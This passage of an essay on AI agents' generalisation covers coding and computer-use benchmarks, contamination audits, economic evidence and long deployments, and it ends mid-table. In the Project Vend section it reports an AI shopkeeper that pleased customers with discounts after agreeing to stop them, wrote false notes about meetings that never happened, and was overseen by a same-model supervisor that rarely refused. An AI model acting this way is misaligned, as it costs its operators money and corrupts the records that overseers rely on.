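The languages were no more common in the second study than in the first, so the low scores in the first can't have shown a fixed limit on what GPT-5.4 could do in them. Among these four languages, rarity doesn't predict the score in either study.

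Access to an interpreter, the program that runs the code, doesn't explain the whole change. In an earlier test listed on the EsoLang-Bench website, Codex had an interpreter and scored only 13.8% on Brainfuck. The later study's long session may have helped, because an agent could reuse code from one problem in the next. The earlier test may also have used a weaker model.

The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. They wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and corrected that program when something went wrong. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse a routine for printing numbers, instead of keeping track of everything in a long string of symbols.

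When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the method depended on having some familiar language to work from.

This result is mixed evidence for the clustering claim. The agents did far better at unfamiliar tasks than the first study suggested, but they did so by turning them into familiar ones. They might handle the kiln notation the same way, by writing a Python program that produces valid firing plans, but they would need something to run the plans on. A Brainfuck interpreter is free and returns results immediately, whereas a real firing takes hours and a bad plan could ruin a kiln full of tiles.

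Weaker agents didn't find the method, and telling them about it hardly helped. With written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. With a small library of working helper code, which contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 7 even with the library. Like the advice, the library is text in a file, so an agent's notes can evidently pass on more skill if some of them are programs.

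The test also showed a large gap between two agents that score similarly on familiar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairs to Python software, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.6%. In the rare languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. They ran in different harnesses, but Opus 4.6 did about as well when Sharma and colleagues moved it to Kimi's, so the harness probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

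There is some evidence that training on other problems can help with rare programming languages. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models were given the full rules and asked to do simple tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge. OpenAI's o1 did better than the other models, and the paper suggests this was because it had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But o1 was the only such model in the comparison, so something else about it could explain the result.

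### Repairs that the models had already seen

Another problem with the scores on SWE-bench Verified is that models may have seen the answers in training. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the agent a report of a real bug, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. People had already fixed these bugs in public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details they could know only from training. All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the lines of code that changed from the task's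 identification number alone.

GPT-5 had the correct repair in front of it while it asked its questions, so it could have revealed part of the answer. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks, and its staff then reviewed the examples it published. OpenAI also found signs that models use remembered repairs while working on a task, not only recall them when questioned. One task could be passed only by adding a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting appeared in a later version of the software.

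OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its older model o3 often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Usually the hidden tests required a detail that wasn't in the task description. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above 83.6% (418 ÷ 500). R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June, which would require passing about 60 of the 82.

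Memory is one explanation for that. Another is that some of the flawed tasks may be solvable. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a very good programmer might guess some of the missing details from the rest of the code. The audit doesn't show how many points of any model's score come from memory, but its findings make a high score on this benchmark poor evidence that a model can fix faults it hasn't seen.

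OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less leakage, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken as well. Even so, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

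Testing an agent on faults reported after its model was trained would solve the problem of leaked answers. But these faults would still be new problems in a familiar field, like the wholesaler's forty questions, because the training data contains an enormous number of repairs to Python software.

### Mathematics and computer use

Progress has been very uneven between fields, and mathematics is the most striking case. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems in between, and the set shrank from 50 problems to 43, but that can't account for much of the rise.

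*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 ordinary computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of them. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the instructions, find the right amount among messy receipts, look up the order in an email account and a bank account, and notice a new email that changes the task while it is working. It should also ask the user about a contradiction in the records.

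The test scores each task on about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The table gives both as percentages. The later figures come from Steel, which tracks published results, and from the software company Vellum, which quotes Anthropic's launch table.

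| Agent | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4 | 68.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7 | 77.9 |

Agents have clearly improved since June, but how much is hard to say. Opus 5's completion rate is 8 points higher in Anthropic's figures than in those of Snorkel AI, which co-wrote the benchmark. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for its run of Fable 5.1. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, not the share of them that Astra finished.

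Full completion is a strict measure, because an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 97.5% of the time, independently, would finish only about half of its tasks. A FrontierMath problem has just one final answer, so comparing the two percentages is a poor way to judge agents' relative skill in the two fields.

Agents also do much better on short computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) showed a top score of 90.2% in August on the original benchmark, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes. So agents still do badly mainly on long computer tasks.

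### Whether progress needs tasks that can be replayed

Patel finds the slow progress on computer use puzzling because success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item has been ordered. In his mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts at once from an identical starting point.

Programming tasks have this property, but a thousand agents can't practise buying something on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of such websites instead, but Patel says building them still takes a lot of human labour.

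The training method that Liu and colleagues used shows why repetition matters. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a value relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the success gets an advantage of about 32 and each failure gets about −0.03, so training concentrates on the success. A single attempt can't be compared with anything, because its score is the group's average. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but they don't reliably identify which action made the difference.

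If Patel is right, agents should become competent in new fields about as fast as developers can build replayable versions of those fields. He expects agents' computer use to improve quickly once they can build good imitations of websites on their own. He is much less hopeful about work that nobody can replay, such as fighting court cases or starting companies.

He names two other possible causes. Training data contains much less high-quality visual material than text, and video fills the context very quickly. Both are plausible for computer use in general, but poor vision probably isn't the main problem with the long tasks, because agents now do well on the original benchmark's short tasks, which require much the same visual skills.

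The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* seem to have more to do with the length of the tasks. The agents mostly handled individual actions well, but they forgot conditions that the user had set, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero even where partial scores stayed high. Allowing more steps isn't enough, since GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether it had 150 steps or 500.

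These failures don't rule out Patel's explanation, because an agent could practise keeping track of a long task if it had the right environments. Such environments can be built, since the benchmark includes 31 imitation websites, among them an email service and a bank. Scores on the benchmark have risen since it came out, as Patel would predict, but so have scores on most other tests.

Comparing mathematics with computer use can't show which explanation is right, because mathematics is not only replayable but also almost entirely text, and most problems fit easily in the context. A better test would be a field that also consists of short texts but can't be replayed, such as negotiating with a supplier. If agents improved there as fast as in mathematics, that would be strong evidence against Patel's explanation.

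### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that agents' competence extends beyond their training data comes from problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained, because it can't have memorised the answers.

Even here, researchers need to check that the problem was really open. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who tried Google's Gemini on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system dealt with 13 of them. Eight of those already had published solutions. The other five solutions seemed to be new, which is under 1% of the list but enough to refute the idea that models can only repeat what they have read.

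In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released (TNW, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how important the results are. If even a modest share of the results are correct and interesting, these models can do much more than recombine familiar exercises.

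They are still new problems in a familiar field. Mathematicians have published extensively about the objects in question and about ways of proving things. A model can also attempt a proof any number of times, and Lean can check each attempt at once. There is no literature on the wholesaler's kiln notation and no checker for it. Patel would therefore expect models to succeed in mathematics, and their success is weak evidence about whether an agent could work out the notation.

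But this reply can become circular too. Calling a field familiar whenever agents succeed in it makes the clustering claim impossible to refute, as does calling every failure out of distribution. Mathematics is a fair case because its large literature and checkable proofs were evident before the models did well. For other fields, people who make the claim should say in advance which ones they consider familiar. A good test would be an invented branch of mathematics, with its own objects and rules, and questions that people find about as hard as ordinary research problems. If an agent did as well there as in number theory, its success would be hard to explain by familiarity with the subject, although it could still draw on its general training in proof.

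## Surveys and field data on economic use

In June 2025, Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He expected AI to take over many separate tasks but thought it couldn't do whole jobs, because agents can't absorb a firm's knowledge and preferences as an employee does. For example, Claude 4 Opus could already tidy his podcast transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it.

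Nobody can test Patel's estimate because progress didn't stop, and he gave no breakdown by occupation to support it. Losing a quarter of white-collar jobs would still be an enormous change. But evidence can bear on his view that firms get less out of agents mainly because agents don't learn on the job. Other possible causes are that agents make mistakes or lack access to the systems they need, that nobody wants to be liable for their work, and that firms are slow to reorganise.

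### Whether developers could collect data for every job

Patel was replying to Douglas and another Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken. In an interview with Patel, Douglas said existing algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Bricken thought automating it would pay even if developers had to teach the model every task individually, and expected it to happen within five years.

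When Patel asked what data they meant, Douglas described training a model on recordings of people's screens at work. Such a model could attempt much longer tasks, and the results of long tasks are often easy to judge, for example by whether a website works and people like it.

Whether it pays to train a model on a task depends on how many people do the task in the same way. Suppose a task takes 5% of the time of a worker who costs $100,000 a year, and collecting the data and training a model costs $1 million. If 10,000 people do the task in the same way, automating it saves $50 million a year. If only the tile wholesaler's bookkeeper does it that way, automating it saves $5,000 a year, and the investment takes 200 years to pay off. Douglas and Bricken therefore have a good case where tasks are common to many firms, and Patel has a good case where they are peculiar to one firm. Neither side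 gives a figure for how much white-collar work is of each kind.

Patel also disagreed with Douglas and Bricken about tax returns. According to Patel, they expected that by the end of 2026 an agent could do someone's taxes on request, including collecting receipts, chasing missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel gave even odds that an agent would manage this for his small business by 2028. His date looks like the better guess, since the best agents still fully complete only about 40% of the long computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. But his reasons were mostly a shortage of training data on computer use and the cost of practising such long tasks, rather than weak learning on the job.

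### What experience is worth in customer support

Learning on the job matters a lot in at least one office job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from the small-business customers of a large American business software company. The average chat lasted 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

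New workers solved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those without AI help reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, an increase of 39%. A worker who never improved would solve 72% as many problems as an experienced colleague. Some of the increase may not come from learning, because the average also rises if weak workers leave, and about 60% of workers in the industry leave each year. Each departure costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000, which gives a rough idea of what firms pay to replace experience.

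If an agent could match a new worker at a small fraction of the wage, many firms would want it even if it never improved. But customer support is probably a fairly easy job for a worker who forgets everything, because each customer brings a separate problem and workers can look things up in the firm's technical documents. Patel's video editor, by contrast, has one client, whose tastes matter every day.

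### How an AI passed on experienced workers' practice

About 1,600 of the workers received an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Its developer had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the firm's chats, labeled with details such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, and the worker decided whether to use them.

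The developer had only two trainers, so members of the same team started using the assistant in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how workers' output changed after they got the assistant with how it changed among workers who didn't have it at the time. They also accounted for each worker's experience and for seasonal effects. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

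New workers benefited most. Those who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months and over 3 after five. Workers with more than a year in the job showed no gain in problems solved per hour. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output and a slight fall in the quality of their chats. These results are consistent with the assistant mainly passing on what good workers already knew. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones in their chats, which fits this explanation.

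This gives some support to Douglas and Bricken's view. The developer trained one firm's experience into a model's weights, even though the model dated from 2020. Pathways AI, which favours separate weight updates for each organisation, argues in an essay that even careful interviews can't extract most of what experts know how to do. No interviews were needed here because the job is done in writing, and the records already showed when good workers ask another question and how they calm an angry customer. The saxophone argument is therefore weaker for jobs like this.

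But the firm had thousands of people doing nearly the same job and a recorded outcome for many of their chats, and the tile wholesaler has nothing comparable. The assistant also gave no suggestions on topics with too little training data, and a person remained in charge of every chat. The assistant shortened chats by 14% for moderately rare problems, compared with 11% for the rarest problems and about 10% for the most common ones, which workers already handled well.

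The study also weakly tests whether the assistant got better with experience. The developer kept training it on new chats, so workers who started using it later got a more recent version. Their output rose about as much in the first month as the earlier groups' output had. A few more months of data made no visible difference, although the later workers may have been harder to help.

The workers learned from the assistant. When it broke down, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but those who had usually ignored its suggestions did not. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

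Results may differ in other kinds of support. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, AI help improved workers' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. The help also disrupted the work of the top performers.

### What firms report

Surveys cover much more of the economy but provide less evidence about causes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents an online survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 1,719 people from 97 countries responded, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

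Of the respondents from these large organisations, 40% said their employer was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Scaling was less common in any single function. Across all respondents, the share was 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and lower in every other function.

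Although 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% said that AI accounted for at least 5% of these earnings and had a significant effect. These answers cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show what agents contributed.

Job losses have also been smaller than respondents expected. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, about half that share reported that it had, and 39% now predict a decline.

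All these figures come from individuals answering for a whole organisation. Few can know what its earnings would have been without AI, and they may disagree about what counts as scaling. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. With 595 respondents from large organisations, chance could move the 40% figure by about four points either way, so the rise from 27% is probably real, at least among people who answer such surveys.

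The gap between personal productivity and company earnings fits Patel's view that AI can do parts of jobs but not whole ones. The gap would also appear if employees saved an hour and then waited for a colleague, or if the cost of AI used up the savings. About 20% of respondents said running costs limited their use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues emphasise reorganisation, because the few organisations with large benefits had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing processes. But causation could also run the other way, since a firm whose agents work well has more reason to redesign work around them.

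### Much more code and a few more releases

Software development provides better data, because developers' tools record most of what they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used internal Microsoft records to help work out when each developer began using an AI tool. They matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, so that AI tools would have less influence on the comparison group.

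The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
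| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A simplified version for one stage looks like this:

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Both inputs, code and human effort, equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 corresponds to the study's estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

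The model doesn't include a reason why human effort is so hard to replace. A project may need a human reviewer because the agent doesn't know the project's history, because the agent's code often contains errors, or because someone has to be accountable for the release. Better learning on the job would directly help only in the first case.

One result does count against Patel, because it shows that AI tools became much more productive through better models and harnesses, without separate weight updates for each user or project. Commits rose 40% with autocomplete alone and 180% with all three kinds of tool, while releases rose 10% and 30% respectively. The effects also followed the timing of major model launches.

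An earlier randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), which Demirer and colleagues mention, gives some support to Patel's view. It found that agentic coding tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, although other studies found gains of 35–40%. People who know a project well may lose time when they hand work to an agent that doesn't know it, and something similar may have happened to the best support workers. But experts also lose time if they have to correct an agent's careless mistakes, which better knowledge of the project wouldn't necessarily prevent.

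The GitHub estimates may partly reflect when developers choose to start using a tool, since someone about to begin a busy project may install one just before writing a lot of code anyway. Matching on past activity can't fully correct for this. Most of the data also comes from public projects rather than firms' internal software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. Many of the additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

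If each developer produces 1.3 times as many releases, 23% fewer developers could produce the same number. That is close to Patel's limit of 25%, though it covers only one occupation and partly reflects tools newer than those he was writing about. But if software becomes cheaper to make, firms may want more of it instead of employing fewer people.

### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than their customers' reported benefits. Sherwood News (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, the investor Elad Gil (2026) repeated rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic were each at about $30 billion, or 0.1% of US GDP. Later that year, Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI was near $70 billion,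 both relying on unnamed sources.

Patel took AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models lacked important abilities. In December 2025 he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. He was exaggerating even then, because $20 billion is three orders of magnitude less than $20 trillion. The two latest figures add up to $135 billion, or about 1/150 of $20 trillion.

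He also expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. If growth continues near the recent rate, revenue will get there well before 2030. It has already passed $100 billion while nearly all deployed agents have fixed weights, so customers are evidently willing to pay a lot for AI that doesn't learn the way an employee does.

These revenue totals don't show that agents can replace employees. They include ordinary chat subscriptions, and many programmers use agents as tools while keeping their jobs. Firms can also spend heavily on trials that fail. Low revenue wouldn't show that the models lack abilities either, because competition can push prices far below what a product is worth to its buyers. Even AI that did the work of an expensive employee might sell for little more than it costs to run.

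### Slow adoption or missing ability

*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) explains why the benefits of AI may lag behind its adoption. Firms have to redesign processes, connect systems and train staff. This work takes time, but the usual statistics don't count its results as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall at first. In the model the paper describes, the statistics underestimate productivity growth most about five to ten years after adoption.

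Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for models that can't do the work. He borrows an argument from Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel argues that AI with the same abilities should be even easier to integrate, since it could read all of a firm's messages and files within minutes. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a firm could take a model it had already vetted and run as many copies as it liked.

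This argument counts against slow adoption being the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that learning is the missing ability. Besides learning on the job, an immigrant can sign a contract, appear in court and log in to systems that companies built for people. An agent that learned perfectly would still be unable to do some of these things.

A reader's comment on Patel's essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, suggests two further explanations. The first is that agents may do good work but not reliably enough for a firm to let them work unsupervised. The second is that models became so useful for programming only after companies put serious engineering into harnesses such as Claude Code. Without those harnesses, people might have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't program well, and they may now be making the same mistake about other jobs.

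These explanations should leave different traces in a firm's daily work:

| What limits the agent | What the firm would notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learning | Staff make the same correction in the sixth month as in the first | Better notes or weight updates |
| Unreliability | Mistakes continue even when the agent has perfect notes | A better model or more checking |
| Missing access | Work stops at a login page or a phone call | Permissions and a better harness |
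| Liability | Correct work waits for a signature | New contracts, insurance or laws |
| Slow reorganisation | Finished work waits for another department | A redesigned process |

Earnings surveys, release counts and company revenue figures contain almost none of this information, but a firm could collect it by recording why each task failed or stopped.

### A field experiment on retained experience

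The clearest test would put the same agent to work in the same firm, with and without retained experience, for several months. Suppose an accounting firm keeps the books for 150 clients. It assigns them at random to three groups of 50, and each group gets a different version of one agent:

- The stateless agent starts every task afresh.
- The stateful agent keeps notes on its clients and on the firm's corrections.
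- The handbook agent is stateless too, but has a guide to each client, written by a bookkeeper who knows the client well.

The three groups would otherwise have the same model, harness, permissions, reviewers and approval rules. If the developer released a new model halfway through, the firm would switch all three groups on the same day or not at all. It should assign each client to a single group, because if two versions worked on the same accounts, the stateless agent would benefit from files the stateful one had organized.

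Reviewers who didn't know which version did the work would record whether they could accept it unchanged, how many minutes they spent correcting it, and whether they had corrected the same mistake before. The firm could then calculate the stateful agent's gain for each month from the acceptance rate, the share of tasks that reviewers accepted unchanged.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of tasks each group needs, where *p* is the average acceptance rate and *d* is the difference the firm wants to detect:

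tasks per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each group needs about 1,500 independent tasks. Tasks for the same client resemble each other, so each group needs more than that, about 5,400 if each client has five tasks a week for six months and the correlation between one client's tasks is 0.02. Each group would have 6,500 tasks, which is enough to detect a five-point gain over the whole period but not in a single month.

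The firm could also withhold the stateful agent's notes on one randomly chosen day in ten, much as the breakdowns left the support workers without their assistant. The clients' files would be as tidy on those days as on any other, so a drop in the quality of the agent's work would show how much it depended on its notes.

If the stateful agent's gain grew to match the handbook agent's, the stateful agent would have learned most of what an experienced bookkeeper could write down. If the handbook helped a lot but the agent's own notes didn't, weak learning would be costing the firm money, as Patel claims. If neither helped, that would support Greenblatt's view that something else limits agents first.

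Approval rules could hide a difference between the groups, though they couldn't create one. If every set of accounts waited a week for a partner's signature, a better agent's work might not reach the client any sooner. The firm should therefore measure the work both when the agent finishes it and when the client receives it. A gain that appeared at the first point but not the second would suggest the kind of bottleneck Demirer and colleagues found in software.

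To test Patel's claim about skills that no notes can teach, the firm would need a fourth group of clients, served by an agent whose weights changed with experience. Repeating the experiment in a job such as video editing, where more depends on taste, would also help, because bookkeeping skills are unusually easy to write down.

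## What goes wrong over long deployments

The accounting experiment would run for six months. In most published tests, an agent works for only hours or days, so the evidence about longer periods comes largely from companies' reports on their own projects.

### A shop run by an agent

One of these projects was a small shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from a wholesaler (actually Andon Labs) and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes because its full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

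The shop lost money. The agent sold tungsten cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that staff could get it free from the fridge next to the shop.

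The agent never acted on the correction about Coke Zero, and it accepted the one about discounts but later went back on it. Its notes may never have included the new discount policy, or it may have read the policy and still given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please, which favours the second explanation.

The agent's notes weren't always true. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting in which Anthropic's security team said someone had modified the agent to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but the agent went back to normal after giving this explanation. A false note about a supplier's prices could have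 misled it for much longer.

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a healthier business. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the business with better tools and new instructions.

| Problem in the first phase | What people changed | Result in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The agent could always see what it had paid for an item | Loss-making weeks largely stopped |
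| Hasty quotes | Instructions required it to research the price and delivery time first | Prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic |
| Careless discounts | A second agent supervised the first, and people later improved the prompts | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled |
| Believing what customers said | No specific defence | The problem continued |

Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to a firm's institutional memory. But humans remembered the mistakes and wrote the procedures, so the shop's improvement is little evidence of what the agent learned for itself. A stateless agent with the same tools and instructions might have done as well. The model also changed, and customers grew tired of asking for deals, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed.

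The supervising agent helped less than the fall in discounts suggests. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it doubled the number of store credits. It was a poor check on the shopkeeper because it ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer prompts stopped this.

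The agents remained gullible. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the supervising agent's name, the shopkeeper agent accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted his way. It eventually announced that a different employee had been elected chief executive.

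These mistakes differed somewhat from the earlier ones, but a shopkeeper who had lost money to one persuasive customer would probably have been warier of the next. A rule against onion contracts doesn't make an agent warier of persuasive customers in general. However, Anthropic hadn't trained a model for the job, and Sonnet 4.5 is now old, so a current model might well be harder to fool.

### A long job with good feedback

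A much larger project went well in 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days, and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Bun had suffered from crashes, partly because it mixed automatic and manual memory management.

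Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. However, Willison (2026), a programmer who had followed the project on his blog, later checked the copy of Claude Code on his computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in it, along with a Bun version number higher than the latest official release. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices. That is good evidence that the port works in practice, but not that it has fewer faults than the original.

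freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a short notice of Sumner's post, describes the rewrite as mechanical and driven by the test suite. This is what made feedback easy. The new program had to do what the old one already did, so the agents could run existing tests, and the old code showed what a failing part was supposed to do. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors before a program runs. Willison's summary adds that Sumner used trial runs and adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in the work.

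If the shopkeeper refused a discount and the customer walked away, no comparable test could show whether the refusal was a mistake.

The port also required little learning on the job. A new agent with no memory of the previous day could find the next failing test, read the old code and carry on, because the progress was saved in the code. So a long project can succeed even if the agent doesn't get better at it. A port has a fixed target, whereas most software keeps changing as its users ask for more.

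### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the requirements do change. An agent writes a program for an initial specification, then extends it as each new specification adds features, over three to eight stages. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add other languages and more complex kinds of search. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in all.

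Each stage starts a new conversation, and only the agent's files carry over. The agent never sees the tests. If it builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version, it has to work around them in later stages without remembering why it made them.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far the complexity of a program had piled up in a few functions, which are the named blocks that make up the code. They first gave each function a mass:

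mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity here is the number of independent paths through it, which rises by one with each simple "if". Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with complexity above 10.

An invented program has ten small functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 4, and one large function that is 100 lines long with a complexity of 16. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has a mass of 160, so erosion is 160 ÷ 320, or 50%. If the agent patches a new feature into the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 24, the function's mass rises to 288 and erosion rises to 64%. The program may still pass all its tests, but the next change will be harder to make.

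Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote nearly the same code for each of seven options, when one shared routine would have been enough.

No agent passed every stage of any problem. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. This measure is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier stages, so a single early mistake can make the later ones fail. But the share of stages at which agents passed the basic tests of the new features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

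Some of this decline may be due to harder specifications rather than bad code. An experiment could separate the two by giving some agents a clean, well-designed program at each stage and others their own earlier work. If both groups did equally badly on the later stages, bad code wouldn't explain the decline.

Human programmers also let their code decay. Orlanski and colleagues examined the history of 473 public Python projects and found that erosion rose in 53% of them. Erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents. The comparison is rough because the projects differ from the test problems in size and purpose, and because under their basic instructions the agents only had to solve the problem and keep track of the software it depended on.

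Asking for better code helped, but it also had a drawback. The table compares the basic instructions with a version that listed bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Stages passed, basic | Stages passed, with advice | Erosion, basic | Erosion, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
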